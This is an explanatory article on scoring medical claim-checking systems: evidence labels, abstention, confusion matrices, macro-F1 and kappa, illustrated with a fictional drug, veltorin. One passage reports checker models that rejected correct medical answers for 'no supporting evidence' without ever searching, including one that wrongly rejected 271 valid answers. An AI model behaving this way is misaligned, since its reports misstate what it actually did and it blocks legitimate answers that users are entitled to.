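# Evaluating support labels and abstention in systems that check claims against medical evidence

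## How a system checks a claim against medical evidence

Medical claim verification is the task of deciding whether written evidence, such as a research abstract, clinical guideline or drug label, supports a statement about health. Most early test sets for automatic systems date from the COVID-19 pandemic, when false health claims spread quickly online. Tools that answer medical questions with large language models now also use this kind of checking. These models are programs that generate text, and they sometimes produce hallucinations, which are fluent statements that are wrong or that no source supports. A common safeguard is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search program fetches documents and the system uses them to write or check its answer.

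The system first labels how the evidence relates to the claim, then determines what to show the reader. An evaluation has to score both the label and the decision about what to show.

### From a question to an action

Suppose someone asks about taking veltorin, a fictional blood-pressure drug, during pregnancy. A language model drafts an answer: veltorin lowers blood pressure, the starting dose is 10 mg a day, it is safe in pregnancy, and it does not interact with ibuprofen.

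The system first splits the draft into claims that make sense on their own. *Fact or Fiction* (Wadden, Lin and colleagues, 2020) requires each claim to express one finding about one aspect of a thing, so a sentence about how far virus droplets travel and how long they stay in the air becomes two claims. The veltorin draft yields four claims. Some systems create the claims before any answer exists. The system in *Claim-Selective Certification for High-Risk Medical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Shao, 2026) does this by filling in templates according to the type of question, such as dosage or pregnancy.

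The next step is retrieval, in which a search program compares each claim with a store of passages and returns the closest matches. Stores vary widely in size. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026) fetched five passages per claim from 627 hand-checked records of European heart guidelines. *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) fetched ten from a store of 30.3 million. For veltorin, suppose the search returns the drug label and two studies of newborns.

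A judge, usually another language model, then compares the claims with the passages. The instructions for the judge in *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), a study of clinical answers with verbatim quotations, make the quotation the only source of support. The judge may read the user's question for context but may not use outside knowledge. For the four veltorin claims the result could look like this:

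| Claim | Drug label | Study A | Study B | Evidence state | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowers blood pressure | supports | silent | silent | supporting | full: state it |
| Starting dose is 10 mg | supports, but 5 mg in kidney disease | silent | silent | partly supporting | partial: state it with the exception |
| Safe in pregnancy | silent | supports | opposes | conflicting | conflict: report the disagreement |
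| No interaction with ibuprofen | silent | silent | silent | insufficient | abstain: withhold it |

A separate step turns the middle columns into the evidence state. Shao gives every claim–passage pair three scores between 0 and 1, for support, conflict and limitation, and keeps the highest value of each across the passages. Say study A scores 0.8 for support and 0.1 for conflict on the pregnancy claim, study B scores 0.1 and 0.7, and the label scores zero on both. The maxima are 0.8 and 0.7, so the disagreement stays visible. Averaging would give 0.30 and 0.27, which are both below the cut-offs of 0.35 and 0.55 in a simpler version of Shao's system, so the claim would appear to have too little evidence. However, taking the maximum means that one misread passage can determine the result.

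Other systems combine judgments differently. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) merges labels from overlapping chunks of text with a logical OR, then flags the whole answer if any claim is unfaithful. Masimov and colleagues, like Huang and colleagues, show the judge all the passages at once, so a single call handles both judging and combining.

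A system can combine evidence incorrectly even when its judge reads every passage correctly. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models notice that two papers report the same trial. When asked which of two new reports came from a different trial, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered correctly in all ten calls for each of three drug claims. In separate calls that asked it to combine the evidence, it counted a second paper from the same trial as independent confirmation in all five calls for each claim. On two further claims, an instruction to group reports by trial cut the error from four calls in five to none. Because the calls repeat the same inputs, they amount to evidence from only five claims. Taking the maximum score avoids this mistake, since a second paper with the same score changes nothing, but it also adds nothing to the score when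 a separate trial agrees.

The last step is to choose an action. The evidence state describes the documents, while the action is a policy about what to do with the claim, so two systems can assign the same evidence state and act differently. When the evidence is insufficient, Shao's system omits the claim. The pipeline of Masimov and colleagues rewrites only refuted claims and leaves unverifiable ones in the answer. The action can also depend on the type of question. Shao favours conditional wording for questions about pregnancy, even when the passages offer some support. Shao also combines the claims into one action for the whole answer, whereas the table above gives each claim its own action.

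### Why support and truth come apart

A correct claim can lack support. The ibuprofen claim may well be true, but none of the three passages mentions ibuprofen. Masimov and colleagues found real cases when they audited 606 refutations by their judge, which covered 160 distinct claims. In 50 of the refutations, the claim was correct according to another source and nothing in the guidelines contradicted it. In another 37, the claim followed a different edition of the guideline from the one in the store.

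A claim labeled "supported" can also be false for two reasons. The first is that the judge misreads the passage. A physician reviewed 100 claims that the same pipeline had accepted, without seeing the machine's verdicts, and found five wrong. For example, one answer gave a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute, but the guideline gives 170. The sample included all 11 claims, out of 300, that a second model had disputed. Three of those 11 were wrong, compared with two of the other 89. Weighting each group by its share of the 300 claims gives an estimated error rate for accepted claims of (289/300 × 2/89) + (11/300 × 3/11), or 3.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.7% to 6.7%.

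The other reason is that the judge reads the source correctly, but the source is wrong or out of date. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (2026) includes medical reversals among its test claims. These are false claims that nevertheless carry a strong evidence grade. A better judge would not help with such claims, because the store needs newer evidence.

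The *MediEval* benchmark (Qu and Färber, 2025) applies this distinction to statements about hospital patients, classifying each as true or false and as supported or unsupported by the patient's record. In one example, the record shows omeprazole for acid reflux, and the statement concerns a different class of drug. The statement is medically correct in general, but the record does not support it. The false-but-supported statements recombine items from the record into a relation that does not hold. For example, if a patient takes one drug for diabetes and another for blood pressure, one such statement would be that the patient takes the second for diabetes. The record mentions the parts of this statement but does not support it in the sense of the veltorin table.

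### Three failures, three scores

Suppose the veltorin answer wrongly calls the drug safe in pregnancy. The search may have missed study B, in which case the judge assessed the claim correctly against the evidence it received. The judge may have received study B and misread it. Or the judge may have correctly found a conflict, but the system printed the claim anyway. All three failures produce the same sentence, so a single score for the finished answer can't identify which one occurred, even though each needs a different repair.

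Wadden and colleagues separate the first two failures by scoring a system twice, once when it finds the abstracts itself and once when it is given the correct ones. That requires a known set of correct abstracts, which nobody has for a chatbot's free-form answers. Huang and colleagues therefore graded the stages directly, on medical answers in which clinicians had marked the errors. Their best retriever together with GPT-5.4 caught only 25.6% of the marked errors. Of that retriever's passages, 14.5% passed all five quality checks, such as covering the right patient group and affirming or denying something. GPT-5.4's reasoning over the passages was sound at every step in 89% of cases, so most of the failures seem to come from the evidence rather than the reasoning.

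A single score can be misleading when comparing judges. Mistral Small 3, a much smaller model, caught 34.9% of the errors and had the higher overall score, but its reasoning was sound in only 64% of cases. Another language model graded the reasoning, and its agreement with human annotators was 0.86 and 0.80 on small samples, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

The action needs its own score because it can repair a bad judgement or make it worse. Masimov and colleagues followed 75 distinct claims that the judge had refuted even though they were consistent with the guidelines. Rewriting turned 15 into errors and weakened 17. Another 18 came out correct, 12 did not change, and the other 13 were still in dispute or ended differently from run to run.

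### The test sets behind today's labels

Four older datasets supplied most of the vocabulary.

For SciFact, from Wadden and colleagues, annotators wrote claims from citation sentences in journal articles and compared them with 5,183 abstracts. Each label applies to one claim and one abstract. Wadden and colleagues note that deciding whether a claim is true overall would take a systematic review by a team of experts.

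In *Evidence-based Fact-Checking of Health-related Claims*, Sarrouti, Ben Abacha and colleagues (2021) built the HealthVer dataset by pairing 1,855 claims about COVID-19 from web search results with statements from research abstracts. One statement can support a claim that another contradicts.

*PubMedQA* (Jin, Dhingra and colleagues, 2019) collects research articles whose titles are questions. The system gets each abstract without its conclusion and must answer the question with yes, no or maybe. *SEMA-RAG* (2026) uses a harder variant that withholds the rest of the abstract too, so it tests retrieval as well as judgement.

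*HealthFC* (Vladika, Schneider and Matthes, 2024) takes its questions from an Austrian fact-checking site with ties to Cochrane, the organisation known for systematic reviews. The site's medical team had already given verdicts on them, based on clinical trials and reviews.

| Dataset | Labelled items | Supported / yes | Refuted / no | Not enough information / neutral / maybe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
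| SciFact | 1,409 claims | 39% | 24% | 37% |
| HealthVer | 14,330 claim–evidence pairs | 35% | 23% | 43% |
| PubMedQA | 1,000 expert-labelled questions | 55% | 34% | 11% |
| HealthFC | 750 claims | 27% | 17% | 56% |

The labels in the last column have slightly different meanings. *Med-V1* (2026) merges several older sets into one benchmark and turns the "maybe" of yes/no question sets into "not enough information". Shao turns PubMedQA's "maybe" into a partial answer, which gives the reader some information, whereas "not enough information" may give none. Newer sets such as *MedFact* (2025) add a separate label for partial support, but the definitions remain in dispute.

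### Precision, recall, F1 and kappa

The class sizes also matter for scoring. A system that answered "not enough information" to everything in HealthFC would be right 56% of the time without reading a word. The usual measures guard against this, and a small invented example is enough to define them. A system labels 100 claims for which experts have already fixed the gold label:

| Gold label | Predicted supported | Predicted refuted | Predicted insufficient | Total |
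|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 54 | 2 | 4 | 60 |
| Refuted | 4 | 5 | 1 | 10 |
| Insufficient | 12 | 1 | 17 | 30 |
| Total | 70 | 8 | 22 | 100 |

This is a confusion matrix. The correct answers lie on the diagonal, and accuracy is their share of the total: (54 + 5 + 17) / 100, or 76%.

Precision takes a column and asks how often a predicted label is right. Of the 70 claims that the system called supported, 54 were, which gives 77%. Recall takes a row and asks how much of a gold label the system found: 54 of 60 supported claims, or 90%, but only 5 of 10 refuted ones. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two,

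F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

and it stays low if either is low. It comes to 0.83 for supported, 0.56 for refuted and 0.65 for insufficient. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the three, 0.68. The ten refuted claims count for as much in it as the sixty supported ones, which is why it falls below the accuracy. A system that called everything supported would still reach 60% accuracy here, but its macro-F1 would be 0.25.

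Unlike these numbers, the matrix shows which mistakes the system made. It labeled as "supported" 12 claims with insufficient evidence and 4 refuted claims, and a system that prints every claim with that label would print all 16. If the system may also decline to answer, the evaluation also needs to measure coverage and selective risk.

Cohen's kappa corrects agreement for luck. With observed agreement p<sub>o</sub> and the agreement p<sub>e</sub> that chance alone would produce,

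kappa = (p<sub>o</sub> − p<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − p<sub>e</sub>).

In the example, chance agreement is the sum of each row total times the matching column total, divided by 10,000: (60 × 70 + 10 × 8 + 30 × 22) / 10,000 = 0.494. Kappa is then (0.76 − 0.494) / 0.506, or 0.53. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Researchers mostly use kappa to compare two human annotators, and it was 0.75 for SciFact's labels and 0.76 for HealthVer's.

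Raw agreement between two models also depends on the mix of labels. In the study by Masimov and colleagues, a second, stronger model re-judged 906 decisions and agreed with the first on 74.2% of them, with a kappa of 0.505. Two thirds of those decisions were refutations, but in normal use the pipeline accepted 14,274 claims and refuted 606. If the sampled claims are typical, raw agreement across all claims in normal use would be about 95%, but kappa would be only about 0.48. Nearly all of the extra agreement would come from claims that both models accept.

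## What supported, partial, conflicting and insufficient mean

Accuracy, F1 and kappa all compare a system's labels with gold labels, so a score means little unless the labels are defined. Research teams define the same few labels differently, so two teams can give the same claim and passages different gold labels without either making a mistake.

### The five evidence states

The table below defines each evidence state and tests it on one claim, "veltorin lowers the risk of stroke".

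| What the passages report | Evidence state | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| A large trial in a broad group of adults found fewer strokes with veltorin than with placebo | supporting | The passages establish the claim as worded |
| A trial found the same, but enrolled only people with diabetes | partly supporting | The passages establish a narrower or weaker claim |
| Two large trials ruled out any useful reduction in strokes | refuting | The passages, taken together, contradict the claim |
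| One trial found fewer strokes and a similar trial found more | conflicting | Some relevant sources support the claim and others oppose it |
| A trial measured blood pressure but did not count strokes | insufficient | The passages establish neither the claim nor its denial |

In the last row, a doctor might infer the claim from the trial because lower blood pressure usually means fewer strokes. Whether a judge may do the same depends on its instructions. In *Tracing the Cascade*, Feng, Miao and colleagues (2026) audited the reasoning of AI agents on biomedical questions. They instruct their judge to accept a claim that the evidence "strongly implies", but to answer "unverifiable" if the evidence does not explicitly address it. The stroke claim could fit both instructions.

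The definitions also overlap. If one small study supports a claim and several large trials contradict it, the evidence fits both "conflicting", because the sources disagree, and "refuting", because the evidence as a whole contradicts the claim. A label guide needs to state which label takes precedence in such cases.

A claim's evidence state can change with the passages, even when the same model judges it. Huang and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the claim that dizziness upon standing is also known as orthostatic hypotension, which a clinician had marked as wrong. The model's output was "refuted" with passages from medical reference texts, which define the condition as a measured fall in blood pressure. It was "supported" with web pages, some of which use the two terms side by side.

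### Three meanings of "partial"

Researchers use "partial" for three situations, and each calls for a different repair.

Support is partial when the evidence covers only some of the claim's details. Suppose the claim is that veltorin lowers blood pressure within two weeks, and the passages confirm the fall but give no timing. The system can drop "within two weeks" and state the rest. *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model that checks medical answers for risks, uses a similar definition, in which part of a judgment has support but at least one essential premise does not.

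A claim may also hold only under a condition, such as a dose or a patient group. *What Makes Medical Claims (Un)Verifiable?* (Wührl, Menchaca Resendiz and colleagues, 2024) checked 1,448 claims from Twitter against research articles and labeled 224 (15.5%) as partially supported. Its example of partial support is evidence more specific than the claim. Dosing often produces this mismatch. Huang and colleagues describe a claim that adults may take 400 mg of ibuprofen every six hours, checked against a passage that gives the dose as 5–10 mg per kilogram of body weight. The two agree for someone who weighs 40 to 80 kg, so the system should keep the claim and add that weight range as a condition.

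The case changes if the system knows the patient does not meet the condition. In an example from the *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report*, an answer cites a US guideline to recommend a statin for a patient whose LDL cholesterol is 195 mg/dL, but the guideline's recommendation excludes levels above 190. The guideline neither supports nor refutes treatment for this patient, so the evidence from this source alone is insufficient. A statin may still be the right treatment, but the answer gives the wrong reason for it.

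Finally, the evidence can be too weak for the claim's wording. *A dataset for evaluating clinical research claims in large language models* (Zhang, Bornet and colleagues, 2025) introduces CliniFact, which is built from registered clinical trials. One trial compared cilostazol with aspirin in people who had already had a stroke. The investigators concluded that cilostazol "seems to be non-inferior, and might be superior". Non-inferior means not worse by more than a margin fixed in advance. The abstract gives good support to a claim that cilostazol is non-inferior, but a claim that it is superior needs softer wording.

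Zhang and colleagues leave the patient group out of their claims because abstracts typically do not give it. Their claim about the cilostazol trial is therefore not limited to stroke patients, and it receives the label "evidence". A scheme that treats a missing condition such as this one as partial support would label the same claim and abstract "partial".

Overstatement is hard to score if a claim loses its hedges before the judge receives it. Feng and colleagues adjust the wording of their test questions to the strength of the evidence, but when they score the agents' reasoning, they use a model to turn "evidence suggests that X inhibits Y" into "X inhibits Y". A cautious sentence and a bold one therefore get the same label.

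Some overstated claims are refuted. *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* includes a claim that the drug crisantaspase alone halts the growth of tumours transplanted into animals. According to the abstract, the drug alone only slowed growth, and a second compound was needed to stop it. This evidence refutes the claim as written, though it would support a weaker claim that the drug slows growth.

A system can't determine from the label "partial" alone whether to cut a detail, add a condition or soften the wording. Shao uses the label for usable information that needs caveats or omissions, which covers all three repairs. A guide can keep a single label for all three, but annotators should then record the reason for it next to the label.

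### Refuted claims and conflicting evidence

One source can refute a claim, but conflicting evidence requires at least two sources that disagree. A system should correct or withhold a refuted claim, and it should report both sides when the evidence conflicts.

Each answer in PubMedQA is based on one abstract. Shao converts "yes" to "full", "no" to "conflict" and "maybe" to "partial", so a single study with a negative result counts as "conflict" even though no second source disagrees with it.

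A negative result may be good news. One question that Jin and colleagues generated automatically from article titles asks whether liver grafts from selected older donors have significantly more of a type of injury caused by returning blood flow, and the answer is "no". Under Shao's conflict action, the system should report a disagreement or a risk, but this result contains neither.

The conversion of "maybe", which Jin and colleagues added for uncertain cases, is also doubtful. An abstract can leave a question uncertain because its results are mixed, the study was too small, or the answer depends on the patient. Only the last reason clearly calls for an answer with a condition.

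Single negative studies could make up a large part of Shao's conflict class. Of the 633 items in the two evaluation sets, 35 have the gold label "conflict". Thirteen of those 35 are in the subset that contains all 60 PubMedQA items, so PubMedQA could account for up to 37% of the class.

Shao's system chose the gold action for 16 of the 31 PubMedQA test items (52%), compared with 93% of the items from openFDA, a public source of US drug label data. Shao concludes that the research answers "do not map cleanly" onto the actions. Most of the PubMedQA errors confused "full" with "partial", so turning "no" into "conflict" explains only part of the gap.

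Shao's conflict label also covers risks on which every source agrees. If a drug label plainly forbids combining two drugs, the policy for interaction questions is to disclose a conflict or risk. A count of "conflict" labels therefore includes both disagreements between sources and clear warnings.

A pharmacist review of 100 of Shao's weak labels suggests that the conflict class is unreliable in other ways too. The final review kept the label "conflict" on two of the seven items that had it, changed three to conditional support and changed two to full support. It moved no items into the conflict class. Seven items are too few for a reliable error rate, but a system trained on the original labels would probably report conflicts where none exist.

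### Null results

A null result, in which a trial finds no statistically significant difference, can refute a claim or leave it open. Take the claim that veltorin prevents more strokes than placebo, and suppose that two trials each report a relative risk, where a value below 1 means fewer strokes with veltorin:

| Trial | Relative risk | 95% confidence interval | Evidence state |
|---|---|---|---|
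| Small | 0.90 | 0.55 to 1.47 | insufficient |
| Large | 1.01 | 0.96 to 1.06 | refuting, if a reduction of 4% or less is too small to matter |

The small trial's results are compatible with both a large benefit and serious harm, while the large trial's results exclude a reduction of more than 4%. Both have p-values above 0.05, so a rule that uses only the p-value can't distinguish them.

Zhang and colleagues use such a rule in CliniFact. When a claim is linked to an abstract with the trial's results, they label it "evidence" if any p-value for the main outcome is below 0.05 and "inconclusive" if all are 0.05 or higher. They use "not enough information" when the abstract gives only background to the trial. The dataset has no label for a refuted claim, so both veltorin trials would be "inconclusive".

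The rule also ignores the direction of the effect. If patients on a new drug had significantly more strokes, the claim that the drug is superior would still count as "evidence". Reviewers revised the test set labels and agreed with the rule in 80% of cases, but the training labels come from the rule alone.

The liver question in PubMedQA comes from a paper whose title reports no significant difference, and its label is "no". So a null result can be labelled "inconclusive" in CliniFact, "no" in PubMedQA and "conflict" after Shao's conversion.

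### Silence, disagreement and an unsure system

Insufficient and conflicting evidence both leave the reader without a firm answer. A better search may find an answer when the passages don't address the claim, but when they conflict, it may only return more studies on each side.

How often a claim appears to have no evidence depends on the search. Huang and colleagues ran 677 claims through four retrievers and gave the results to the same judge. The judge labeled 26% of the claims "no evidence" with one retriever but only 8% with another. The share with mixed evidence rose from 4.0% to 6.6%, so some claims that appear to have no evidence may have conflicting evidence.

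Human annotators can also miss evidence that exists. In the study by Wührl and colleagues, annotators read the first five search results for each claim and then refined the search. If they found nothing after three minutes, they labeled the claim "unverifiable". They gave 447 claims this label, although they were confident that evidence existed for about 20% of them. An "insufficient" label is therefore easier to interpret if the dataset also records where the annotators searched and for how long.

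A search can also hide disagreement by stopping early. Feng and colleagues query four kinds of source in a fixed order and stop at the first that returns anything. If a supporting study is in the first source and an opposing one is in the last, the judge receives only the supporting study.

A judge's uncertainty is separate from the state of the evidence. For example, a judge can have high confidence that two trials conflict, or low confidence in its label for a single clear trial. Label names sometimes blur this distinction. Huang and colleagues call mixed evidence "ambiguous", which could also describe an unclear passage or an uncertain judgment. Evaluators can measure uncertainty separately, for example by running the judge several times on the same input and comparing its answers.

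Some models reject claims for lack of evidence without looking for any. In a test from *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report*, Qwen3.5-4B had a search tool and 706 medical answers to check, but it used the tool for only 39 of them. It rejected one correct answer on the grounds that it had retrieved no supporting evidence, although it had not searched. Another model, Baichuan-M2-32B, never searched and rejected 557 of the answers, including 271 of the 353 it should have accepted. "Insufficient evidence" would be a misleading label for these cases, because the models had not checked what evidence existed.

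### One claim under six label schemes

A search for evidence on the claim "veltorin lowers the risk of stroke in people over 50" returns two trials. Trial A enrolled people aged 51 to 69 and found a relative risk of 0.70 (confidence interval 0.55 to 0.89, p = 0.004). Trial B, the large trial from the table of null results (p = 0.69), enrolled people aged 70 or older. Its investigators concluded that veltorin does not prevent strokes in this group.

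By the definitions used here, the evidence partly supports the claim. Age could explain why the results differ, and a narrower claim about people under 70 survives. Other schemes give different results:

| Scheme | What receives the label | Label for the stroke claim |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | a claim, given all the passages | ambiguous or refuted |
| Feng and colleagues | a claim, given all the passages | refuted |
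| *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* | a model's verdict on the claim | partial if the model accepted the claim, supported if it rejected it |
| Zhang and colleagues | a claim, given one abstract | evidence for trial A, inconclusive for trial B |
| Wührl and colleagues | a claim, given one article | partially supported for trial A, partially refuted for trial B |
| Shao | a whole answer | conflict or partial |

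Huang and colleagues instruct their judge to answer "refuted" if the passages contain information that directly contradicts the claim, and "ambiguous" if some passages support the claim and others contradict it. Trial B fits the instruction for "refuted", and the two trials together fit the one for "ambiguous". The prompt does not specify which label takes precedence, so two careful annotators could choose different labels.

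Feng and colleagues require the judge to answer "refuted" if the evidence supports one part of a claim and contradicts another. They score a refuted claim with a penalty of 1, an unverifiable one with 0.5 and a supported one with 0. The stroke claim thus receives the same penalty as a claim that is wrong for every patient, and a larger penalty than a claim with no evidence. This strict rule may suit a search for errors, but it gives a system no credit for the part that is right.

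*LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* uses labels that grade the model's verdict on a claim rather than the claim itself, which makes them easy to misread. If the model rejects the stroke claim because veltorin does not work above 70, the evidence supports that verdict, and the label is "supported". If the model accepts the claim, the label is "partial", although trial B opposes the claim and could also justify "unsupported". The "unsupported" label applies when the evidence opposes the verdict, when it does not address the verdict, or when the model retrieved nothing. A fourth label, "undetermined", applies when missing material or unclear label definitions prevent an assessment.

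Zhang and colleagues never combine the two trials, so their scheme produces two correct labels for one claim. In the study by Wührl and colleagues, the label depends on which article the annotator uses.

Shao sets an explicit order for labeling the whole answer. The system abstains if it can state no claim, and otherwise reports a conflict if it has found a material one. If neither applies, it chooses between full and partial. The stroke claim leads to "conflict" if the system treats the difference between the trials as material, and to "partial" if it treats age as a condition. One disputed claim can therefore make the label for the whole answer "conflict", even if all the other claims have good support.

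Merging labels can change a score even when the judge's answers stay the same. The 25.6% of clinician-marked errors that the best retriever and GPT-5.4 caught for Huang and colleagues counts only "refuted" verdicts as detected errors. The team also tried broader definitions, and compared the results with those on SciFact-Open, a version of SciFact with a larger store of abstracts:

| Verdicts counted as errors | Clinician-marked errors caught | F1, clinician-marked answers | F1, SciFact-Open |
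|---|---|---|---|
| Refuted | 25.6% | 35.2 | 72.5 |
| Refuted or no evidence | 41.9% | 44.2 | 64.4 |
| Refuted, no evidence or ambiguous | 55.8% | 51.1 | 64.0 |

The broadest definition more than doubles the share of errors caught and raises F1 on the clinician-marked answers, but it lowers F1 on SciFact-Open. A comparison between two systems is therefore fair only if both use the same conversion.

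### What a label guide must state

A label guide must settle at least four points before annotators start:

- The unit of judgement. The guide should state whether a label applies to a claim and one source, a claim and everything the search returned, a whole answer or a model's verdict. If annotators label one source at a time, the guide also needs a rule for combining the results.
- The order of precedence. One workable order first asks whether any passage addresses the claim. If sources disagree, it asks whether a condition explains the difference, and the evidence is partly supporting if so and conflicting if not. If they agree, the annotator chooses between supporting, partly supporting, refuting and insufficient. Under this order the stroke claim is partly supporting, provided that annotators accept age as the explanation.
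- The treatment of conditions. Annotators need to know what to do if a claim holds only for some doses or patients, and whether a claim that names no patient group applies to everyone. They also need a rule for a known patient who does not meet the condition.
- The treatment of null results. The guide should name the smallest effect that would matter to patients. A null result then refutes a claim of benefit if its confidence interval excludes a benefit of that size, and is otherwise insufficient.

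## Accuracy by label and by type of claim

Once a label guide is in place, the simplest score is accuracy. Shao reports 90.0% accuracy for actions on 319 test questions, compared with 55.2% for a simpler version of the system that uses plain score thresholds. Shao also reports results by source and claim type, and how well a lookup table does without any evidence. These results support a much more modest reading of the 90%.

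### How Shao's system reaches an action

Shao's system drafts claims from templates and keeps each claim's highest scores for support, conflict and limitation (a sign that the claim holds only under certain conditions). The scorer combines word overlap between the claim and the passage with a fixed list of cue phrases from drug labels and abstracts. A phrase like "contraindicated in" would point to a conflict.

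A selector then uses the three maxima and the question type to give the claim a status:

| Status | Treatment of the claim |
|---|---|
| Certified | state it directly |
| Condition-limited | state it with caveats |
| Conflicting | report the disagreement or risk |
| Omitted | leave it out |

The system then turns the statuses into one action for the whole answer, in the order given earlier. It chooses "full" over "partial" only if all the required critical claims are certified.

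The question type matters most in the selector. Suppose someone asks whether veltorin is safe in pregnancy, and the claim's maximum scores are 0.6 for support, 0.1 for conflict and 0.2 for limitation. The version with plain thresholds would choose "full", because it requires a support score of 0.35 to state a claim. The complete selector has separate rules for pregnancy questions that favour conditional wording, so the same scores can lead to "partial".

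The selector's code contains 141 fixed numbers. Two of its rules depend on the source of the passages. Dosage instructions in an openFDA drug label can raise the support score for a dosage claim, and review articles from PubMed can lower some answers from "full" to "partial". Shao moved each of the general thresholds up and down by 0.05, and no result changed, because the important decisions depend on the rules for specific question types. When Shao tested those rules, the largest loss was 4.1 points, which came from subtracting 0.10 from the support scores for questions about what a drug treats.

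The full collection has 2,223 questions, of which 2,103 come from public sources and 120 are synthetic. Shao keeps the synthetic questions out of the main results and divides the others into 1,470 for training, 314 for development and 319 for testing. The test questions come from four sources:

| Source | Test items | Correct actions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| openFDA drug labels | 209 | 195 | 93% |
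| FAERS, the FDA's database of reported side effects | 41 | 41 | 100% |
| PubMed literature | 38 | 35 | 92% |
| PubMedQA | 31 | 16 | 52% |
| All | 319 | 287 | 90% |

### The same accuracy from different mistakes

The gold actions in the test set are 187 full, 112 partial, 20 conflict and no abstain. Shao tests abstention separately by removing all the evidence. A program that always answered "full" would be right on 58.6% of the test set. Shao's "retrieval only" baseline, which states every available claim and never chooses between actions, has the same score. Its score on the development set, 49.7%, also equals the share of "full" items there.

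Shao's comparison of 90.0% with 55.2% is accurate, but the baseline is weak. That baseline, the version with plain thresholds, got 176 test items right, 11 fewer than a program that gives every item the same answer.

Only 20 items in the test set (6.3%) are conflicts, so a system that missed all of them would lose 6.3 percentage points of accuracy. Shao's system made 32 errors, more than the number of conflicts. The two invented systems below also make 32 errors each. System A confuses only "full" and "partial", while system B never predicts "conflict" and labels all 20 conflicts "full".

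| | System A | System B | Always "full" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, full | 171 of 187 (91%) | 181 of 187 (97%) | 187 of 187 (100%) |
| Recall, partial | 96 of 112 (86%) | 106 of 112 (95%) | 0 of 112 (0%) |
| Recall, conflict | 20 of 20 (100%) | 0 of 20 (0%) | 0 of 20 (0%) |
| Accuracy | 90.0% | 90.0% | 58.6% |
| Macro-F1 over three labels | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.25 |

Shao publishes confusion matrices only for the sources with the highest and lowest accuracy, so readers can't tell whether the real system is closer to A or B. An evaluation should give recall for every label, with the counts used to calculate it, and macro-F1 as a summary.

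An evaluation should also report the whole confusion matrix, because macro-F1 doesn't measure how harmful a mistake is. Suppose system B labeled the 20 conflict items "partial" instead of "full". Its readers would then see a caveat, which is probably safer than a plain statement. Accuracy and recall would stay the same, but macro-F1 would fall from 0.62 to 0.61.

Recall estimates are imprecise for labels with few gold items. With 20 conflicts, each one changes recall by 5 percentage points, and a system that found 16 would have a recall of 80% with a 95% confidence interval of 58% to 92%. "Abstain" has no gold items, so its recall is undefined. Counting its F1 as zero would lower system A's macro-F1 from 0.92 to 0.69, so a paper must state which labels it includes in the average.

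The gap between accuracy and macro-F1 also appears in tests of newer models. *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 systems on 750 questions about the records of real hospital patients. The verdicts were yes, no, and two kinds of "indeterminate", one for missing data and one for cases that remain medically ambiguous. Macro-F1 was lower than accuracy for every system, with accuracy ranging from 65.3% to 76.1% and macro-F1 from 0.555 to 0.701.

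The choice of measure can change which system looks better. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had higher accuracy than GPT-5.6 Luna (70.7% vs. 66.8%), but Luna had a slightly higher macro-F1 (0.588 vs. 0.586). The rare labels explain the low macro-F1 scores. Depending on the system, answers that data were missing were right 46% to 67% of the time, and answers of "medically ambiguous" were right 26% to 65% of the time.

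The gold verdicts in this test come mostly from a vote of three models, which matched a clinician's verdict on 64 of 70 cases. GPT-5.5 was one of the three and also had the highest accuracy of the 16 systems. It led Claude Opus 5 by only half a point, so its part in the vote could account for the lead.

### Why a balanced test set does not settle the matter

Including equal numbers of each label in a test set helps prevent a system from scoring well by giving every claim the same label. Reisle, Grisdale and colleagues (2025) did this in *Evaluating Language Models for Biomedical Fact-Checking* for claims from CIViC, a public database on the medical meaning of cancer mutations. Their test set has 689 supported claims, 666 refuted ones and 700 without enough information, so using one label throughout scores at most 34%. To reach this balance, they edited or generated 1,112 of the 2,055 claims,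 because curators seldom record negative findings.

However, the balance makes precision look better than it would be in use. Take a checker that finds 90% of the refuted claims and wrongly flags 10% of the others. If π is the share of refuted claims, r the recall and f the share of other claims that the checker flags by mistake,

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π)).

With a third of the claims refuted, precision is 82%. If only 7.8% are, it falls to 43%, although the checker has not changed.

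Reisle and colleagues found errors in 7.8% of a random sample of 90 real database entries. Their pipeline labelled up to 85% of test claims correctly when it had to find the passages itself. It flagged 278 of 1,431 real entries, and an expert could review 245 of those. Only 91 of the 245 (37%) needed a correction, had one pending or had already been rejected by the editors. The flags are still useful to editors, who would otherwise have to read every entry, but nobody could have predicted the 37% from the 85% accuracy on test claims.

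Unlike precision, recall does not depend on the mix of labels, as long as the items within each label stay similar. If a paper reports recall and the confusion matrix, readers can work out precision for the label mix they expect in their own setting.

### Accuracy by type of claim

The same problem arises with types of claim, since a system may do well on common questions and badly on dangerous ones. Shao reports seven types that were hard. The intervals below are 95% Wilson intervals, which work better for small samples than the usual "plus or minus" formula.

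| Claim type | Correct | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indication (what a drug treats) | 16 of 31 | 51.6% | 35% to 68% |
| Pregnancy | 8 of 14 | 57.1% | 33% to 79% |
| Lactation | 5 of 7 | 71.4% | 36% to 92% |
| Interaction | 13 of 17 | 76.5% | 53% to 90% |
| Dosage adjustment | 9 of 11 | 81.8% | 52% to 95% |
| Dosage | 11 of 12 | 91.7% | 65% to 99% |
| Special population | 9 of 9 | 100% | 70% to 100% |

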